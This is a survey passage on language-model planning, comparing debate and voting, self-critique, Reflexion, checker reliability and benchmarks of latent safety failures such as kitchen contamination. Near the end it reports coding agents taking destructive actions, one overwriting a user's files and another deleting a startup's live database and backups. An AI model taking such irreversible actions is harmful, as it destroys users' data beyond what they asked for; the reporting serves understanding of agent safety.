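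Results from Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analysed again, show how the choice of baseline changes the conclusion:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 |
| Five agents that debate | 71.5 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 74.7 |

Debate among the five agents produced better results than a single answer, but worse results than a vote on the agents' first answers, which they gave before reading one another's. The debate also took more computation than the vote.

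The difference in cost can be large. Suppose *K* agents answer in *T* rounds, and in each round after the first, every agent reads the others' latest answers. If *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, the debate costs as much as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent answers. With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as the answers, this comes to 20. A fair comparison would therefore use a vote of 20 answers, not five.

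Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of how discussion can lower accuracy. In each round, let an agent with a wrong answer switch to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switch to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *q* of the agents start with the right answer, that share changes by

(1 − *q*)*a* − *qb*

which is negative whenever *q* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). For example, if *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that are right 60% of the time gain 6 points from a round of discussion, and agents that are right 80% of the time lose 2. Real agents do not switch at constant rates, but the model shows why a method that helped a weak language model may harm a strong one. A 2026 study of tool use by Kim and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi summarises, points the same way. The benefit of adding agents levelled off once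 a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time.

Much of this evidence comes from debates about questions with one correct answer. MAP's modules have different jobs, and testing a move against two rules, as a Monitor does, is easier and more precise than arguing about an answer. The comparisons therefore weaken the general case for adding modules more than the case for a Monitor.

### When separate modules can add something

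If every module receives the same description of the problem, messages between them cannot add information about the right answer. They can only help the modules make better use of what the description already contains, and a single model can do that too by reasoning for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026) make this argument formally in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. In their experiments on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or outperformed multi-agent systems when both used the same number of reasoning tokens.

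The argument assumes that a single model makes perfect use of everything in its prompt. Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to become competitive when this assumption fails, for example because the prompt is too long or confusing. The million-move experiment is an extreme case because the full list of moves would not fit into one answer from any of the models discussed here, and each move depends only on the current position.

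Modules can also help if they have different information. A camera can show that the milk has slipped, and a simulator can show that the door is closed, but a second call to the same language model with the same prompt can't provide either fact. Language models do not always combine separate information well, however. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent a different part of the evidence for a four-way choice and had the agents discuss it, the agents scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The experiment used only one open-weight model, and stronger models may do better.

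Reasoning models can probably do much of what MAP's modules did for GPT-4. Within a single answer, they can propose an action, check it, predict its result and return to an earlier step. This would explain how recent models solve disguised planning problems without modules. The evidence is indirect, because Mondal and colleagues tested only GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. A direct test would give a current reasoning model and a modular system built from it the same amount of compute on the same planning problems, then remove one module at a time.

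Some reasons for dividing a system don't depend on how well the model reasons, such as precondition checks that take little compute and local repairs like SAGE's. Separate modules also leave a record of which one produced an error, whereas an error in one long chain of reasoning can be hard to locate.

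## Reflection and self-critique

The Monitor in the Modular Agentic Planner rejects invalid moves that the same language model has proposed. Many systems use self-critique without separate modules. The model writes a plan, looks for mistakes in it and tries again. In experiments published in 2024, this raised GPT-4's score on Blocksworld from 40% to 55% but lowered its score on graph colouring from 16% to 2%. Later, a newer model with more detailed checking instructions gained about 40 points on Blocksworld from self-critique. The result depends mostly on how often the model accepts its wrong plans and rejects its correct ones.

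### Revising, retrying and resampling

Researchers use the terms "reflection" and "self-correction" for several different procedures. The table shows three of them applied to the closed-fridge plan, in which the agent tries to take milk from a fridge without opening it.

| Procedure | What happens to the plan | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The model rereads the plan, may notice that the door is closed, and rewrites it. The agent has not acted yet. | The model finds nothing more to improve, or it reaches a limit. |
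| Reflexion | The agent tries the plan and fails. The model notes that it should open the fridge first, and the agent starts the task again. | The agent succeeds, or it runs out of attempts. |
| Resampling | A checker rejects the plan, and the model writes another one from the same prompt. | The checker accepts a plan, or the system runs out of attempts. |

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it. Each new prompt contains all the earlier drafts and comments, and the loop runs at most four times. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. With GPT-4, for example, the preference score for conversational replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

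Mathematics, the task most like planning, hardly improved. GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its own answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain was more than 5%. The models could evidently correct some mistakes once they were told an answer was wrong, but they seldom noticed the errors themselves.

### The Reflexion loop

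Reflexion adds experience from earlier attempts. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. An agent attempts the task. In the household tests, it was a ReAct agent.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If it failed, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do next time.
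4. The system stores the lesson and returns the environment to its initial state.
5. The agent tries again with the stored lessons in its prompt.

All the learning happens through lessons kept in the prompt, and the model's parameters do not change. In the household tests, the prompt holds only the three most recent lessons.

The best-known result comes from the household tasks in ALFWorld, where the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of retries, about 22 percentage points more than ReAct alone. The plain ReAct agent could also retry after failing, but it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The result was striking for a GPT-3-generation model, though newer models can complete most of these tasks with plain ReAct.

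ALFWorld reports when a task is complete, so Reflexion did not have to judge its own success in this test. A simple rule ended an attempt if the agent had taken more than 30 actions, or had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times. In a separate test with questions about Wikipedia articles, the system compared each answer with the correct one and retried only the questions it had answered incorrectly. A household robot usually has no such signal of success, and it cannot return the kitchen to its initial state for another attempt.

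For programming tasks, the model had to generate its own feedback by writing tests for its code. Of the programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, two sets of Python problems. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them with a single answer and 68% with the full method. It solved 60% with tests but no written lessons, and 52% with lessons but no tests, because without tests it kept editing programs that were already correct. The gain and the drop are only four problems each, but they suggest that reflection needs a reliable signal of failure.

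### When checking helps

A short calculation shows how reliable the signal has to be. Let *p* be the probability that a plan is correct. Let *t* be the probability that the checker accepts a correct plan, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A share *pt* of all plans is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted plan is correct is therefore

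*P*(correct | accepted) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that 40% of plans are correct (*p* = 0.4), and that the checker accepts 80% of correct plans (*t* = 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.3). Of 100 plans, it accepts 32 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. So 32 of the 50 accepted plans are correct, or 64%.

If *f* is 0, as with a sound verifier, every accepted plan is correct. If *f* equals *t*, the formula reduces to *p*, so an accepted plan is as likely to be correct as an unchecked one. If *f* is larger than *t*, an accepted plan is less likely to be correct than an unchecked one.

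The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, because checking multiplies the odds that a plan is correct by *t*/*f*. Since *t* cannot exceed 1, a checker that already accepts most correct plans can become much more useful only by accepting fewer wrong ones.

A limit on retries changes the result, because the checker may reject every plan. The next table assumes that *p* is 0.4 and that the system returns its last plan if it runs out of attempts.

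| Checker | 1 attempt | 2 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.3 | 40% | 52% | 58% | 64% | 64% |
| *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0 | 40% | 59% | 72% | 98% | 100% |
| *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

With one attempt, the checker makes no difference, because the system returns the plan whether or not the checker accepts it. A more cautious system could refuse to act on a rejected plan. In the first row, it would act on half of the tasks after one attempt and be right on 64% of those.

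The table also assumes that attempts are independent and that *p*, *t* and *f* are the same for every problem. Suppose instead that the model succeeds 80% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 40%, but resampling without a limit now gives 46% in the first row instead of 64%. On the problems the model never solves, the system keeps resampling until the checker accepts a wrong plan.

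Finally, *t* and *f* must describe how the checker performs on this model's plans, because a model may approve a wrong plan for the same reason it wrote it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of bias in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 open models on nine sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using a checker from a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

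Lu and colleagues also tested the formula by resampling with 144 pairs of models. Its predictions matched the measured gains more closely with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three, as expected, since the formula assumes no limit.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4's self-critique on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The other two kinds were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, the version with disguised names.

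GPT-4 checked each of its answers in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected an answer, the next prompt included all the earlier answers and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's checks with sound verifiers, such as VAL for the planning problems. They varied how much feedback the verifiers gave, and finally removed the feedback and repeated the original prompt each time.

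| Problems solved (%) | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier, verdict only | Verifier, first error | Verifier, 15 samples without feedback | Verifier, 25 samples without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

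Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four kinds of problem, though by only two problems on Game of 24. It raised the score on Blocksworld, a result that the paper's summary of "significant performance collapse" leaves out.

Sound verifiers improved results on every task tested, and most of the gain remained when GPT-4 received no criticism. On graph colouring, 15 fresh samples did as well as 15 rounds of feedback. Resampling also uses fewer tokens per attempt, because the prompt does not grow. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from many guesses and a reliable way to choose among them, which supports LLM-Modulo's division between a model that proposes plans and external critics that check them.

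Blocksworld is again an exception. Telling GPT-4 the first error in its plan raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% for telling it only whether the plan was correct and 72% for drawing 25 fresh samples. GPT-4 could apparently use the information about the error on a common planning problem with familiar names.

The researchers measured GPT-4's checking separately, on 4,100 proposed solutions for Game of 24 and 500 for each of the others.

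| Task | Wrong solutions accepted (%) | Correct solutions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5 | 97.1 |

Self-critique lowered performance on graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected almost every answer, including correct first answers, and the system eventually returned a later answer that was often worse. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. Many of its objections concerned connections that did not exist in the network.

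For Blocksworld, the formula predicts that 75% of the accepted plans would be correct, but the loop solved only 55% of the problems. One likely reason is that the problems vary in difficulty. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each problem, 15 independent samples would include a correct plan for more than 99.9% of them. They did for only 68%, so there must be many problems that GPT-4 almost never solves, where almost any plan it accepts would be wrong.

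*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports the same rise from 40% to 55%, apparently from an earlier version of the same work. GPT-4 had approved 92 of the 100 plans on which the loops ended, and 54 of those were correct and 38 wrong. There were 45 wrong plans in total, so it had approved 84% of them. This rate is far higher than the 18.6% in the table because the loop ends as soon as GPT-4 approves a plan, so nearly every wrong plan at the end is one that it approved.

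### Why later experiments found larger gains

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reported a much more favourable result with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote a plan, then checked and revised it for up to ten rounds with no outside signal. VAL measured the accuracy of the final plans. The last column of the table shows the results when VAL also replaced the model's own checks.

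| Task | No critique (%) | Self-critique (%) | VAL as the checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

When the model checked each plan five times and took the majority verdict, its score on the smaller Blocksworld problems rose to 89.3%. Without voting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on these problems and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. Most of the remaining errors in the loop were wrong plans that the model had accepted.

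The instructions for checking made a large difference. The full prompt contained the rules of the domain and eight worked examples of checks. It also told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed these parts one after another in tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 Blocksworld problems.

| Checking prompt | First plan correct (%) | Final plan correct (%) |
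|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, majority of five verdicts | 57.1 | 84.6 |
| Full prompt, one verdict | 56.2 | 79.7 |
| Also without worked examples | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| Also without the rules | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| Also without the three instructions | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Only a general request to verify the plan step by step | 56.1 | 57.5 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared when the request was general. The detailed prompt makes the model act as a precondition checker, which includes keeping a written record of the state. In one published run, the model found that a step in a draft plan required picking up a block with another block on top, and it identified the earlier step that had put the second block there.

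Bohnet and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with Stechly and colleagues' checking prompts. Self-critique raised the score only from 18.5% to 19.2% when the problems were in ordinary language and the model was not asked to reason step by step. It raised the score from 39.2% to 65.0% when the same problems were in PDDL and the model was asked to reason step by step. The choice of model therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement.

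Part of the gain may also come from reasoning in general rather than from criticism. The planning prompt told the model to write only the plan, so the model could not reason in writing until the check. In Movie, a very simple domain, self-critique raised the score from 3.8% to 100%, but a model in an earlier study had already scored 100% when asked to reason before answering. The full method with five verdicts used about 14 model calls per problem, and Bohnet and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among 14 plans.

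Models trained to reason at length seem to gain less from a separate check. Lu and colleagues found almost no benefit when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models checked their own answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of these models' solutions, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did benefit somewhat. A model that has already checked its work while solving a problem will probably approve the answer when asked to check it again. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for leading models.

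*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a less favourable result. It describes 50 planning tasks in ordinary language and checks every action against hidden PDDL rules. Self-Refine changed the success rates of four models by at most five points in either direction, while using about five times as many tokens as a direct answer. Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised its success rate from 57.5% to 77.5% and used only about three times as many tokens as a direct answer, although with 40 solvable tasks even this gain could be due to chance.

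The researchers also added a critic that reviewed each action before the agent took it. Violated preconditions still ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 0.6% to 15.0%, because every rejected action used part of the agent's budget. The critic was the same model reading the same history, and it could not look at the current state.

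The test setup put these methods at a disadvantage. None of the four models was a reasoning model, and the Self-Refine prompt allowed comments only on names and format, so the model could not have corrected a missing precondition. An invalid action ended the attempt permanently, so the Reflexion agent could write lessons only about malformed calls. The results are therefore stronger evidence against adding a critic that has no new information than against checking preconditions carefully.

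### Judging household plans

A language model can also check plans it did not write. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, used 100 recordings from TEACh, a dataset of people doing household tasks in a simulator. The recordings include unnecessary and mistaken actions, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. A judge model flagged actions to remove and missing steps, then a planner model made the changes. The two repeated this for up to five rounds.

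In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, and 93% of its flags were correct. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 68% of the errors, and all of its flags were correct. A rule-based program found 22%. With repeated rounds, Gemini 2.5 in both roles found 89% of the errors, and 99% of its flags were correct. The paper's abstract reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but these figures come from different judges. The judge that found 90% of the errors was correct in 80% of its flags.

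This result does not contradict the GPT-4 experiments, because the judges looked for faulty actions in sequences written by people rather than in their own. Many of the faults were also visible in the text alone, such as switching off a microwave that nobody had switched on.

The scores are calculated per error, not per completed task. If a plan contains three errors and a judge finds each independently with a probability of 80%, it finds all three only about 51% of the time. Hariharan and colleagues report that 96.5% of the sequences needed at most three rounds, but this means only that the judge found no more errors by then.

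The judges had more trouble when an action's purpose depended on a distant step. They missed cases where someone picked up an object long before using it, and sometimes removed necessary actions. In a task to set the dinner table, a judge wrongly flagged picking up a plate a second time.

Models can also select plans as training data. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, trained Qwen3-14B on 24 of its own Blocksworld plans. In the first comparison, the version trained on plans VAL selected solved 102 of 160 new problems, and the version trained on plans the model selected solved 69. The advantage was not consistent over eight further training runs. The two selections could differ in at most 11 of the 24 plans because the other problems had only one candidate. The experiment could therefore easily miss a real difference in selection quality.

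### Wrong diagnoses and repeated actions

Even with a reliable signal of failure, an agent has to work out what went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that a single early decision can cause a run of hundreds of steps to fail, and that language models can be unreliable at finding that decision in long records.

An example in Shinn and colleagues' paper shows that a wrong diagnosis can still be useful. An agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on the lamp from there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The order was not the problem, but the reflection also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, the agent again picked up the mug first, and this time it succeeded.

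Other wrong diagnoses persist. In a case from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an ALFWorld agent had to clean a cloth but began by picking up a hand towel. It could hold only one object, so every later pickup failed with the message "Nothing happens". The agent could not tell whether its hand was full or the object could not be picked up, and it carried an incorrect reflection into later attempts. A precondition check would have reported that its hand was not empty.

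*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) identified 16 ALFWorld tasks on which Reflexion agents were stuck in this way. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks mentioned the correct target object. The agents kept acting on a false belief about the task, even though the environment restated the correct task at each attempt. When a program extracted signs of failure from the record, replacing the model's own diagnosis, 86% of the notes mentioned the correct object. The agents still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, so naming the object was usually not enough.

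Some agents don't change their behaviour after a failure. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a model trained by imitation that tried to put a cloth in a cabinet, failed, and repeated the same action more than 30 times until the run ended. A model trained to evaluate actions recovered from a similar failure after several attempts. Reflexion's rule about repeated actions would interrupt such a loop, but the agent would still have to find an action that works. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections didn't help.

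Sometimes an agent correctly diagnoses its failure but lacks the knowledge to fix it. *ReflexGrad* (2025) analyses 33 ALFWorld tasks that a reflecting agent based on Qwen3-8B failed. In four of them, the model that scored the agent's progress had repeatedly rewarded irrelevant actions. In eight, the agent did not reach the right object within 55 steps. In the other 21, it did not know which object to use. For instance, it could recognise that the food was not heating, but did not know that it needed the microwave. One line in the prompt could supply that fact, which the agent could not learn from more reflection.

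## Plans that run without an error and are still wrong

A latent failure gives an agent no sign of a problem, not even food that stays cold, because every action runs. *SIMMER*, a simulated kitchen that Lu and colleagues published in June 2026, tests language models for such failures. In the paper's main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks it, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board.

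| Step | Precondition check | Hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| slice chicken on board | passes | The board is contaminated. |
| cook chicken | passes | The chicken is safe to eat. |
| slice lettuce on board | passes | The lettuce is contaminated. |
| put lettuce in bowl | passes | The bowl is contaminated too. |
| serve salad | passes | Somebody may fall ill. |

None of the preconditions mentions bacteria, so every step passes the check. Whether a failure is latent depends on which rules somebody has written. If slicing vegetables required a clean board, a checker would reject the third step, and the mistake would become an *immediate failure*, meaning one that violates a precondition.

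Some latent failures are reversible. An agent that forgot the salt can add it later, and one that left the stove on can switch it off. Lu and colleagues call a failure irreversible if no later action can restore a valid state, as with the contaminated salad. The same vegetables could be safe in a stew, because SIMMER counts contamination as a failure only if the agent serves the food without cooking it.

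A loop that replans only after an error misses both kinds of mistake. It starts a repair when an action's preconditions are not met, but they were met in all five steps above. Switching off the stove would take a single action, but nothing prompts the agent to do it. Inspecting the salad at the end would be too late to save the lettuce, so the agent has to foresee the problem before it starts slicing.

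### Failures in the simulated kitchen

SIMMER has 77 actions and 262 objects. Its 100 tasks come from recipes on the websites wikiHow and Instructables, and a typical one takes about 25 steps. The model receives the task, the objects with their properties, and the preconditions and effects of every action. It then writes the whole plan at once.

The simulator also tracks facts that aren't in the preconditions. When raw meat or an unwashed vegetable touches a surface, the simulator marks the surface as contaminated, and then marks the next food that touches it as contaminated too. After the last step, it checks for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on.

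Lu and colleagues tested six models in March 2026, before newer models such as GPT-6 Astra came out. The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans fell into each group. The columns overlap, and the two columns about plans with no immediate failure were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Model | No failure of any kind | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | No immediate failure | No immediate failure, but a latent one |
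|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 56 | 24 | 26 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 32 | 20 | 34 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 29 | 28 | 15 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 52 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 48 | 36 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 46 | 34 | 1 | 0 |

Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans contained latent failures, and at most 17% were free of errors. Most of the plans with latent failures also had immediate ones. The simulator keeps running after a failed precondition, so it counts latent failures in plans that would have stopped early in a real kitchen. Of the 600 plans, 81 had no immediate failure, and 38 of those (47%) had a latent one.

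The most common cause was contamination spread by contact. Models also left out steps that recipes take for granted, such as washing vegetables, and steps needed after the dish was ready, such as turning off the oven.

### Fewer errors, more latent failures

Lu and colleagues compared several planning methods using GPT-5.4. Inner Monologue and ReAct received an update on the state after every action, while the other methods wrote the whole plan without feedback. The table gives failures per plan, and the latent failures include the irreversible ones.

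| Method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Plans without failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13 |
| ProgPrompt (a prompt written as program code) | 2.64 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 19 |
| Examples of latent failures in the prompt | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 32 |
| Self-Refine | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 35 |
| Counterfactual foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54 |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15 |
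| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10 |

ReAct nearly eliminated immediate failures but produced more latent ones than the baseline. Its 100 plans had six immediate failures in total, but 90 of the plans failed in some way. At least 84 plans therefore ran without an error and were still wrong, compared with 13 for the baseline.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions an agent takes while replanning give it more chances to spread contamination, but they report no test of this explanation. The comparison also leaves out an obvious combination, a ReAct agent that checks for hazards before each action.

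LLM+P produced no plans. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its PDDL translation, which missed the kitchen's implicit constraints, but a planner that lacks a safety rule would normally return an unsafe plan rather than no plan. Errors in the translated files seem a more likely cause.

*Counterfactual foresight*, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, is a longer prompt. Before writing each action, the model must work through these checks:

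1. Establish the current state, such as what the agent is holding and which appliances are on.
2. Check that the action's preconditions hold.
3. Predict what the action will change.
4. Look for hazards, such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables.
5. Revise the action if any check fails.

The prompt also includes an instruction to check the final state. In one task, following the baseline plan meant handling raw bacon, touching the bread with unwashed hands and leaving the stove on. The plan written with foresight placed the bread and cheese steps before the bacon and included switching the stove off.

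Foresight produced the best results in the table, but two of the six models were also set to reason more with it. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the baseline prompt and at high effort with foresight. Claude Opus 4.6, whose latent failures fell by 72%, had extended thinking switched on only for foresight. The other four models kept the same settings, and their latent failures fell by 16% to 26%. The prompt evidently helps, but much of Claude's larger gain may come from the additional reasoning.

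The size of the gain for GPT-5.4 is also uncertain. Latent failures fell by 0.77 per plan in the main results, but by 0.58 in the paper's significance test.

Lu and colleagues then tested parts of the foresight prompt separately on GPT-5.4:

| Failures per plan | Baseline | State tracking only | Safety checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
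| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

State tracking prevented most immediate failures but no latent ones. A model can accurately track where the board is and what lies on it without considering whether the board is clean. If this version also ran at high reasoning effort, then more reasoning alone does not prevent latent failures, and the model needs something to prompt it to check for them.

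### What the prompts gave away

Showing GPT-5.4 examples of latent failures reduced its total failures to 1.70 per plan, almost as low as the 1.62 with Self-Refine. The Self-Refine and foresight prompts in the paper's appendix contain no such examples, so examples did not contribute to those methods' gains. However, both prompts name the hazards that the audit checks for. The Self-Refine prompt includes questions about raw meat, unwashed vegetables and appliances left on, and the foresight prompt mentions shared cutting boards and uncooked eggs.

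The baseline prompt mentions none of these hazards. It tells the model to open containers, hold one object at a time and satisfy every precondition. The baseline results therefore measure whether a model accounts for food safety without being prompted to, while the improved results partly measure whether it follows a checklist. A fairer comparison would give every method the same list of hazards.

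*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025), a household benchmark, shows how much such a list can matter. It scores success and safety separately on 150 tasks. Making toast, for example, succeeds if the slice ends up on the plate and is safe if the toaster ends up off. On the 100 tasks in VirtualHome, a ReAct agent using GPT-4.1-Mini had a success rate of 47% and a safety rate of 30%.

On the other 50 tasks, which came from BEHAVIOR, removing the safety guidelines from the prompt lowered the same agent's safety rate from 60% to 28% and its success rate from 60% to 44%. When a stronger model reviewed the agent's first attempt, removing the guidelines lowered the safety rate only from 74% to 70%.

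SIMMER's audit may also flag some harmless plans. Its eggs start out dirty, and Lu and colleagues count cracking an unwashed egg as a mistake. But the US Department of Agriculture advises people not to wash shop-bought eggs, because producers have already washed them. The published pseudocode makes no exception for appliances that should stay on, such as a freezer. It also checks every ingredient for contamination, although the paper's text limits this check to food the agent serves.

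The same audit misses other latent failures. The pseudocode does not check for missing ingredients or an open fridge, so a plan that omits baking powder, one of the paper's own examples, could produce a flat cake with no failure recorded.

The percentages apply to one kitchen with one set of rules. Other settings also require tracking facts that no precondition mentions, but a warehouse or a laboratory has different hazards. A checklist for these places would be harder to write because fewer people know what to include.

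### Dangerous plans in other settings

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced DESPITE, a larger benchmark of 12,279 tasks that covers dangers outside the kitchen. In one task, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Either leaving it on the table or putting it in a drawer achieves the goal, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

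DESPITE describes each task in PDDL and adds a hidden counter, *d*, that starts at 0. Certain actions increase *d* under particular conditions. For example, putting a knife on a table increases *d* if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and *d* is still 0. The model's input includes the fact that the child is near the table, but not the rule that makes putting the knife there dangerous.

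The test covered 23 models and 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote working plans for all but 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous for about 28%. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was the safest, with plans that were both working and safe for 81.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working plans for 93.0% of the tasks, but its plans were both working and safe for only 44.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also scored how well models avoid danger regardless of whether their plans work, by having the simulator supply any missing precondition and continue. Among 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of working plans by 26.8 percentage points but the share of plans that avoided danger by only 4.5 points.

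Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp raised the share of working plans from 51.4% to 99.3%, but the share that avoided danger rose only from 46.4% to 56.9%. Similarly, in the SIMMER experiment, state tracking prevented immediate failures but not latent ones.

The researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary chores. A language model wrote the tasks and people reviewed them, but some of the dangers are debatable. For example, a robot counts as unsafe if it salts a dish without first checking how salty it is. Models did worst on social and privacy rules, such as not interrupting a church service. GPT-5's plans were safe in 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers and 63.5% of those with social ones.

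An earlier study found the same gap between accepting a reasonable command and carrying it out safely. In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models commands with a hidden hazard, such as heating foil-wrapped chicken in a microwave. The models correctly accepted all of these commands, but even the best, OpenAI's o1, wrote a safe and complete plan for only 44.75% of them. It failed on 34% of the commands because of missing steps, and on another 12.25% because of grammar errors, which would have stopped the plan before it did any harm.

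### Valid commands that destroy data

Software agents can also do irreversible damage with commands that the computer accepts. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files.

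On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the missing folder's name. The next file moved there then takes the same name and replaces the first. The agent missed that its command to create the folder had failed, so the moves could run and destroy the files. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss.

An agent can do damage without any earlier command failing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 made one call to a cloud provider that deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The incident took nine seconds. The provider accepted the call, but would have rejected it if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete live data.

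### False reports of success

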